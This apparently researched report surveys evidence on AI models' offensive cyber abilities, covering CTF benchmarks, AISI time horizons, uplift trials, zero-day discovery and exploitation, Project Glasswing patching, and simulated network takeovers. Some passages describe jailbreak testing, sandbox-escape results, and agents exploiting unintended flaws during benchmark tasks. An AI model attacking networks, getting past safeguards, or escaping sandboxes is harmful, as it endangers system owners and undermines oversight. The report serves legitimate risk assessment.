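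An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful to somebody who checks its work. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. A skilled attacker could presumably also give agents the parts of an attack they do well and do the rest without them, so agents that rarely succeed without help could still make an attacker much more capable.

### From writing code to attacking networks

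Coding tests mostly bear on the first two abilities in Shevlane and colleagues' checklist, finding flaws and writing exploits. As with bug fixing, the results are easy to check, because an exploit generally either works or doesn't, just as a repair passes or fails its tests. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding success, has driven progress where computers can check the answers. Models that keep improving at repairing software will therefore probably get better at exploiting it too. AISI's separate February 2026 estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks, 4.7 months, was close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software results.

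Choosing what to do inside an unfamiliar network is more like the work agents still do badly. An intruder has no hidden tests to pass, may not know whether an action has helped, and can ruin the operation with one conspicuous mistake. Coding benchmarks don't penalise agents for actions that would attract attention, so they provide almost no evidence of how well agents can evade defenders.

These tests also show little about whether AI-written code is safe to install. SWE-bench checks that a repair works and that existing features still work, so a repair could pass and still introduce a vulnerability. Reviewers of SWE-bench Pro found that between 4% and 9% of its tasks had tests too loose to catch even incomplete work. Very little is publicly known about how well models could deliberately plant bugs and get them past reviewers.

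Among nuclear-related networks, coding scores are most relevant to those in offices and laboratories, which run a lot of ordinary software. They are much less relevant to plant controls, where an attacker also needs engineering knowledge.

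## Hacking challenges, for models alone and for people with AI help

Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) measure attack skills more directly than coding tests do. The solver has to exploit a deliberate flaw in a target to recover a hidden string of text, called the flag. Students and professionals have long used these puzzles for practice and competition. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) calls such contests the "de facto benchmark" for AI agents' security skills.

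### What a CTF measures and leaves out

Most CTFs are sets of separate puzzles that test different skills, such as breaking weak encryption, attacking a badly written website, or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Scoring is easy, because a solver who produces the flag has almost certainly solved the puzzle. Testers can also run the same puzzle many times, on many models, for a few dollars a run.

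The features that make CTFs convenient also make them unlike real attacks. Designers build each puzzle to have a solution, so the solver knows a flaw exists and roughly where to look. A real intruder may spend weeks on a system that has no usable flaw. The puzzle also ends when the solver finds the flag, and clumsy attempts carry no penalty. Of the skills on Shevlane and colleagues' checklist, CTFs test finding and exploiting flaws. They test little of the decision-making needed inside a large network and usually don't test evading defenders at all.

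In an attack-and-defence CTF, every team runs identical systems and has to protect its own while attacking the others'. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) used this format to test agents. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that AI agents succeeded only 20% to 40% of the time in these contests. The models were much weaker than today's, but the result suggests that live opposition makes the task harder.

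### From quiz questions to expert tasks

Many early tests of models' security skills were quizzes, such as CyberMetric, which has about 10,000 multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that models scored about 70% on tests of this kind, but much lower in the attack-and-defence contests and only 22% on challenges involving robots. They concluded that knowing about security does not imply being able to attack or defend.

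Researchers then built practical test suites, including InterCode-CTF (2023), NYU CTF Bench (2024) and Cybench (2024). Many AI companies adopted Cybench to test new models. These suites have the same contamination problem as public coding tests, because they are public and people often post solutions to old competition puzzles online.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its tasks private and grades them by the skill a person would need, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert. An expert task can require up to ten years of experience. Models succeeded on under 9% of apprentice tasks in 2023 and around 50% by 2025, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

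No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The score is averaged over five attempts at each task, each using up to 50 million tokens.

AISI's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, published at the end of April 2026, gave Mythos Preview a lower score of 68.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* listed four models' results on the expert tasks:

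| Model | Success on expert tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The Decoder did not explain why the 68.6% differs from the earlier 73%, but such a small gap may not mean much. All four scores are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each. If AISI did use 21 tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 72 of 105 attempts. A score of 73% would have required 77 successes, and luck could easily account for the difference of five.

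AISI may also have changed the tasks between the two reports, since the size of its suite varies across publications. At some point it received a newer version of Mythos Preview, but that version did better on other tests, so it probably doesn't explain a lower score.

The same caution applies to the ranking. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 outperformed Mythos Preview on CTFs, but the difference was within the margin of error. The gap of about 16 points between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 is much harder to attribute to chance.

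By mid-2026, agents were also solving most of the puzzles in live human competitions. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that they could reliably solve most standard challenges that involve corrupting a program's memory, and even some against web browsers. It attributes the browser results to the large amount of published browser research, which in effect trains the models on the target.

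People still had an advantage on the hardest attacks on the core of an operating system, and on obscure targets with little public documentation. Some equipment in nuclear plants and military networks is presumably similarly obscure, which may give it some protection. The paper expects people's advantage to be temporary.

### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI also turns results from its "narrow cyber suite" into a time horizon, as METR does for software, but uses a success rate of 80% instead of METR's usual 50%. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that results for old and new models are comparable.

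In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The slower rate would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 in one year and by 8 in two, while the faster rate would multiply it by about 5.9 in one year and by about 34 in two.

Two models then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Seven months of growth at the faster rate would bring that to about 45 minutes by April 2026. But Mythos Preview, announced that month, solved all six tasks in the suite longer than eight hours, on every attempt and within the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

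Six tasks are too few to show that the horizon jumped from 16 minutes to over eight hours. A model that could solve only 70% of all the eight-hour tasks AISI might have written would still have a 12% chance of solving all of a random six (0.7^6). AISI also has only a few human timings for these six tasks, so some may be shorter than estimated.

The token counts are another reason for doubt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a rule of thumb that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and more for longer tasks. Mythos Preview did the eight-hour tasks with at most 2.5 million tokens. Newer models tend to use fewer tokens on CTFs, but these six tasks may also be easier for AI than other tasks that take a person as long.

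In the same post, AISI estimated the frontier horizon at roughly two hours under the 2.5-million cap. That is probably a fairer figure than eight hours, and still more than twice what the faster trend implied.

The trend has other weaknesses. AISI fitted it to only a few models, although leaving out any one of them keeps the pre-Mythos estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The experts AISI timed might be unusually fast or slow. As with METR's suite, the best models now fail too few of the long tasks, and without the token cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

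A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, gives some support for the general pace. The study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success bar, which gives longer horizons than AISI's 80%, so the two groups' horizons in hours are not comparable. The doubling times are easier to compare, and both groups found that progress had sped up.

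### More tokens, higher scores

AISI's token cap makes models look weaker than they are. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave agents much larger token budgets than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 of AISI's CTFs, and all ten were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

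The effect on time horizons is large:

| Estimate | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, one recent model, 80% success | about 40 minutes (2.5 million tokens) | about 4 hours (50 million) |
| AISI, the frontier, 80% success | about 2 hours (2.5 million) | about 14 hours (50 million) |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex, 50% success | 3.1 hours (2 million) | 10.5 hours (10 million) |

The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, but the direction is the same in every row. The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

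Each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. The sums are still small for a serious attacker, since AISI's runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If a model solved a task in 30% of its $10 runs, each success would cost about $33.

Extra tokens probably help less in some real attacks than in CTFs. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes, and that they may be weaker where feedback is missing, late or unclear. McFadyen and colleagues note that agents in the CTF runs learned whether each answer was correct and could try again.

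### Does the ability belong to the model or the scaffold?

The scaffold can affect performance as much as the budget does. In attack-and-defence contests, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that matching a model with a suitable scaffold changed performance by a factor of up to 2.6. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger effect from a command-line test in which one model's success rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold.

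Riegler and colleagues argue that current tests overstate harm and credit the model with abilities that belong to the whole system.

Their evidence for the first claim comes from jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. They used a group of small AI agents to send 225 harmful requests each to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Another AI model judged whether each request had worked. One author then read every response it counted as a success and checked whether it contained anything a person could use to cause harm.

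| Target | Successes according to the AI judge | Responses with usable harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 137 of 225 (60.9%) | 103 (45.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90 of 225 (40.0%) | 0 |

The judge had often mistaken Claude's neatly structured refusals for compliance. The zero depends on one person's reading, and there is no record of the individual decisions. Three automated graders with a published scoring guide put Claude's rate between 1.9% and 11.6%. Even the highest rate is far below 40%, so the criticism of the judge holds up.

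A capture-the-flag (CTF) attempt succeeds only if the agent recovers the flag, so no judge has to decide whether the attempt looks harmful. A CTF can still overstate the danger of a model because it leaves out the defenders and other obstacles that a real attacker would meet.

The second claim matters more for CTFs. Riegler and colleagues wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws and had a very small model look for them. The model has 1.2 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and can run on a laptop. Together, the model and a scaffold that included conventional tools for scanning and testing code found all nine. When the researchers removed the parts they had built by hand, the model pointed to two of the right lines but couldn't trigger any of the flaws, so it would be badly wrong to credit the model alone with finding all nine.

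Riegler and colleagues accept that this is a narrow case. They had refined the scaffold over five versions against the same nine flaws, and they didn't try a larger model. They also paired a weak model with an elaborate scaffold, whereas AISI uses strong models with a simple one. AISI can't say exactly how much the model and the scaffold each contribute to a score. But when it ran different models with the same type of scaffold, newer models made better use of large budgets, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the models.

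Riegler and colleagues' work is not reassuring, though, because they also concede that a developer's test result is only a lower bound. This is consistent with AISI's finding that capped budgets understate ability. A result can be attributed to the wrong component and still underestimate what the whole system could do.

The owner of a network has to worry about the whole attacking system, whichever part of it makes an attack succeed. Knowing which part is responsible matters more to governments, because withholding a model helps only if attackers need that model.

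Riegler and colleagues discuss the United States' suspension of foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic understood that the trigger was a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government lifted the order within three weeks, after its researchers tested the safeguards. Riegler and colleagues conclude that whoever builds the scaffold should also have a duty to assess what the model and scaffold can do together.

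### People with chatbots, and agents on their own

A model's score when working alone doesn't show how much the model would help a person. Researchers can measure that with an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it.

AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants. Some were novices, and others had technical backgrounds. Half had chatbot access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had up to eight hours to work through three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges.

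The estimates of how much AI helped were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain the differences between the groups. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but that result wasn't significant either.

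A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If the two skill groups were about equal, each comparison had around 40 people per side, and chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 20 points. The trial is good evidence that 2025 chatbots didn't turn novices into capable attackers, but weak evidence that they gave novices no help.

Two other findings help explain the small effect. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, which suggests it was more useful for starting a challenge than for finishing it. The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

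RAND's Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

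The results differ strikingly from those of the first study. The models were newer, and they ran as agents, whereas a chatbot's user has to carry out each suggestion and report back. The two studies can't show which change mattered more. In at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, so not every solution was fully independent.

The second study had no new group of novices either. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible because the prompts were simple, though a real novice might give up earlier than a researcher or fail to notice a stuck process.

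Other comparisons of people with and without AI are less rigorous. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and training, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a contest of 36 challenges in November 2025. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* reports a solve rate 3.2 times higher for the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the advantage shrank to 70%, so much of the larger gap may reflect human teams that signed up and barely took part. Teams also chose whether to use AI, and the keener or more skilled ones may have been more likely to do so.

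IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported that experienced teams gained the most from AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results. In RAND's trial, novices appeared to gain more. Neither comparison is strong enough to settle which group benefits more. The smallest study, Schachner's *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent framework to attempt tasks from a national contest. One person's experience can suggest what to look for in a larger trial, but it can't show how much AI helps people in general.

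Little is known about how much the newest models help people hack. AISI's December 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did not measure this, according to Help Net Security. As agents do more of the work themselves, the question may matter less for novices, who could hand over the whole task, but it still matters for skilled attackers, who could share the work with an agent.

The ability that RAND found in Opus 4.6 is also no longer limited to models that a company can monitor or withdraw. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months.

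Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems now, or will be able to very soon. Among nuclear-related networks, this applies most directly to internet-connected office and laboratory machines that are behind on their updates. Plant systems may go unpatched for longer, but an attacker would have to reach them before exploiting a known flaw.

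## Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

Real software, unlike a CTF challenge, has no planted flaws and so no guaranteed solution, and experts have often searched the same code for years. Testing models on zero-days also avoids contamination, since a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. But nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so researchers can't count the ones a model misses.

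### From a flaw to an exploit

An attacker first has to find something in the code that looks wrong. Many suspected flaws turn out not to be real, so the attacker next has to prove that the flaw exists, often with an input that triggers it and crashes the program. The attacker then has to write an exploit that achieves something useful, such as running their own code on the machine. Software makers build in defences that make this last step difficult.

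AI systems were finding real flaws well before 2026. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found one in the database program SQLite before the faulty code reached an official release. In August 2025, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source code for flaws. They found 54 that the organisers had planted and 18 others that were already in the code.

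*CyberGym* (2025) tests whether agents can prove that a flaw exists. In each of its 1,507 tasks, an agent receives a description of a known flaw and the unrepaired code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. In a separate open-ended search of 431 projects, agents found 25 zero-days.

Exploiting flaws was much harder for models than finding them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, almost never exploited flaws without human help. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was far better. The table compares the two models on CyberGym, Anthropic's own test with the Firefox browser, and the benchmark in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026).

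| Test | Step | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Proving a known flaw | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Exploiting a known flaw | 0.8% | 72.4% |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting a known flaw | 1.7% | 17.5% |

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do this. They attribute the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, developers can't easily keep making models better at programming without also giving them this ability.

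### What the 72.4% figure means

The Firefox figure comes from the Mythos Preview system card, the report on safety and abilities that Anthropic published with the model. Readers can easily mistake the figure for the share of browser flaws that the model can exploit.

In this test, Mythos Preview tried to exploit flaws in Firefox that Opus 4.6 had already found and that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had fixed in the next version. Anthropic sorted the resulting crashes into 50 categories and gave the model five attempts starting from each category, for 250 in all. The model could see the whole set of crashes and choose which flaw to use. It gained full code execution, meaning that it could run its own code, in 181 attempts (72.4%) and partial control in another 29.

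Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. The target was only one component of Firefox, without the browser's sandbox (the barrier that keeps a hostile web page away from the rest of the computer) or its other layers of defence. The 72.4% figure therefore measures how reliably Mythos Preview could pick a good flaw from a supplied set and exploit it in a weakened browser, not the share of computers running Firefox that it could break into. The skill is still valuable, since an attacker may need only one good flaw.

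### ExploitGym and standard defences

ExploitGym is a better guide to the share of known flaws that models can exploit. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in ordinary programs, the core of the Linux operating system, and V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. In each task, an AI agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has two hours to write an exploit that recovers a hidden string. A separate AI agent checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

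Wang and colleagues first switched off some standard defences, then repeated the tasks that each model had solved with those defences on.

| Model | Tasks solved, defences off | Tasks still solved, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, but Mythos Preview solved 45 tasks, about 5% of the full set. A real attacker would often face further obstacles, because a complete browser has more layers of protection than the part Wang and colleagues tested.

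The test also understates the models' abilities in other ways. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and each model had only one attempt. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Agents also recovered many hidden strings by finding and exploiting a flaw other than the one supplied, which didn't count as a success. GPT-5.5 did this 90 times and Mythos Preview 69 times.

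GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task. With the defences off, it produced 120 working exploits at about $260 each, including the cost of failed attempts. This assumes the attacker already has a flaw to work on.

The academic authors designed the benchmark, although they had co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic helped to produce the Mythos Preview results, and only a Claude-based judge checked them, so they are less independent than the other results. Wang and colleagues tested models with the companies' safety filters off, so the scores measure the models' ability and don't show what an ordinary customer could get from them. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit.

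Models do worse when they have less information. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, including some flaws the researchers had planted. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, found and exploited 16.1% of the flaws, and 33.0% when given more concrete hints. An attacker without the source code or a good description of a flaw may therefore do much worse than the best benchmark scores suggest. Agents did also find previously unknown flaws in popular projects.

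### Anthropic's search for zero-days

Carlini and colleagues also had Mythos Preview look for flaws that nobody knew about. They gave it access to a program and its source code, and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. They reported thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

The oldest flaw they described was 27 years old. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the average cost per finding was about $500, not counting checking and repairs.

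In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave complete control of a server, with no human help after the initial request. It did less well against Linux. After several thousand scans, it had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them. It could exploit other flaws that gave full control to somebody who already had an ordinary account on the machine.

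According to Anthropic's system card, an outside tester found that an early version of the model also failed to discover any new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

The OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws have been patched by the software's makers, which is good evidence that they were real. In April, however, over 99% of all the flaws had no patch, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published digital fingerprints of some of the unpublished reports, which will let it prove later that it had the reports at the time, but not that they are correct. The claim to have found flaws in every major operating system and browser therefore rested largely on Anthropic's word.

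The security expert Bruce Schneier criticised this secrecy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He gave no figures, but he may be partly right. Carlini and colleagues had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked with the older Opus 4.6, although they say Mythos Preview finds more. Schneier didn't discuss exploiting flaws, and the ExploitGym results are stronger evidence that Mythos has an advantage there.

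### OpenAI's evidence for rating Astra Critical

OpenAI needed evidence that Astra could find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help. Its announcement reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8. This was much better than the results in an assessment that the UK and US governments' AI institutes published in July. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the best closed models in that assessment achieved full code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, achieved it on none.

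OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it also tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, reported that Astra's best rate of successful code execution on this set was nearly 40%, compared with about 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer flaws may have been harder, or Astra may have memorized some of the older ones. Either way, the 40% is probably a better guide to how Astra would do on an unfamiliar flaw than the perfect score is. Astra also found and used two zero-days during this test, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

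The two expert-led tests come closest to the definition of Critical. In one, Astra combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the other, it went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

These results are impressive, but OpenAI produced all of them itself. Its announcement named neither product and did not say how many attempts Astra needed or how much the experts guided it. Astra solved none of the hardest tasks on real software and hardware in Irregular's tests, but those tests may have used harder targets or a smaller budget, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Together they suggest that Astra can sometimes defeat well-protected software, but they don't show how often.

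Anthropic reported in its September system card that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test, the company's main measures of exploitation. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the company claimed another improvement in finding flaws.

### Many findings, few patches

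Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and maintainers of important software access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. The project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

The project quickly produced more findings than people could handle. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* reported that by late May, Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that on 22 May, the company's public dashboard listed 1,596 flaws that it had reported to maintainers and 97 that maintainers had patched.

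Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analysed the figures for 2 November, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Fixed | 217 |

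Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the 5,276 findings that remained in the ledger. That is very low after seven months, and the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. Only 0.6% of all suspected flaws had a fix, but that figure is too harsh a measure because Anthropic (2026) counts every distinct crash or suspicion as a candidate before anybody checks it. The ledger covers open-source software, so it doesn't show how many flaws companies fixed in their own products. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports more than 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July.

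Checking suspected flaws is one bottleneck. As of October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and said it was held back by how many findings its people could validate. Automation may help with part of this work. Bloomberg Opinion reports that a Microsoft tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in the core of Linux. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, still have to decide what to fix and write a patch that doesn't break anything else. Several have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

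The rate of false positives depends on who checks the findings. Anthropic claimed in November that 94.2% of the findings its partners had reviewed were real, although Garrity questioned how it had counted duplicates and withdrawn reports. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity.

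These figures differ partly because a reviewer may confirm a bug that the maintainer doesn't consider a security problem. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. Stenberg's results come from one project, which may not be typical, but they show why the number of suspected flaws is a poor measure of how much Glasswing has improved security.

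Severity ratings have a similar problem. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's rating in 89% of 198 early reports. Of 1,752 later findings that the model rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed that severity for only 62%. The later figure is a better guide to how much to trust the model's high and critical ratings, because it covers only those ratings and comes from a larger sample.

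### The race between patching and exploitation

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody writes a patch and system owners install it. Releasing the patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws, and it chose 40 that looked exploitable. It wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

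Suppose an owner installs a patch 30 days after its release. If an attacker needs three weeks to write an exploit, the machine is exposed for nine days. If the attacker needs only one day, it is exposed for 29 days, even though the owner patches just as quickly.

According to Bloomberg Opinion, many organisations still typically take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws, and one study found that companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported in November that Google had found at least one real operation that no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into an attack.

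An attempt to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, went badly in October 2026. Two groups of defenders had found the flaws with AI help before attackers did, but they lost much of their head start when details leaked before the patch was ready. Sundararajan's *Black October* cites a claim by the head of the internet company Cloudflare that attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions. The first patch also did not cover older versions of PHP.

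Anthropic's researchers expect defenders to benefit more from AI in the long run. They point to fuzzers, tools that feed programs huge numbers of random inputs to make them crash. Software makers now rely on fuzzers, though people once worried that they would mainly help attackers. Some evidence supports this optimism. Google found that attackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026, according to Bloomberg Opinion. That share could rise quickly if AI makes exploits much cheaper to write.

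Faster patching doesn't help against attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. Help Net Security reported that a suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a zero-day in VMware's server-management software for more than two months before a fix existed. Until a fix is available, owners of affected systems have to rely on other defences, such as restricting access and watching for unusual activity.

AI can also speed up repairs. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets some customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers have finished testing them. Installing patches this early may suit a company that can quickly undo a bad update, but it is much less suitable for industrial equipment, where a faulty patch could interrupt a physical process.

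The makers of long-lived systems may also no longer support them. In November, SonicWall told customers to replace an old generation of its firewalls immediately. On an isolated network, somebody has to carry each patch in by hand, so known flaws may remain unpatched for a long time.

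## Attacks on simulated company networks

A working exploit usually gives an attacker access to one machine, but the target is often several machines further into the network. Cyber ranges test whether a model can get from that first machine to the target. They provide most of the public evidence about the third ability on Shevlane and colleagues' checklist, making good decisions after gaining access. A few newer ranges also provide some evidence about evading detection.

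### How testers build and score a range

Experts build a range by setting up a network of virtual machines and services, putting vulnerabilities in some of them, and arranging the vulnerabilities into a chain in which each step makes the next one possible. For example, one step might reveal a password that the attacker uses in the next step to log in to a server. AISI's chains start after the attacker has gained access to the network. The testers give the agent a goal and a token budget, then leave it to work without help.

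Testers can count how often the agent takes over the whole network, or how many steps it completes on average. Counting steps is more informative when few models finish, because it distinguishes a model that fails near the end from one that fails at the start. But the steps aren't equally hard, so a model that completes half of them is not necessarily halfway to a takeover. An intruder who gets only partway through a company network could also do real damage, such as reading many people's files.

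This design makes an attack easier in two ways. An attack route always exists, because the designers built one in. AISI's early ranges also had no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent could try many approaches without having to avoid detection.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to a full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. That averages roughly 38 minutes per step, so no single step need be very long, and the difficulty is in completing the whole sequence.

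AISI gave each agent up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower (an industrial network that the next section covers). The newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

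| Model | Complete takeovers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

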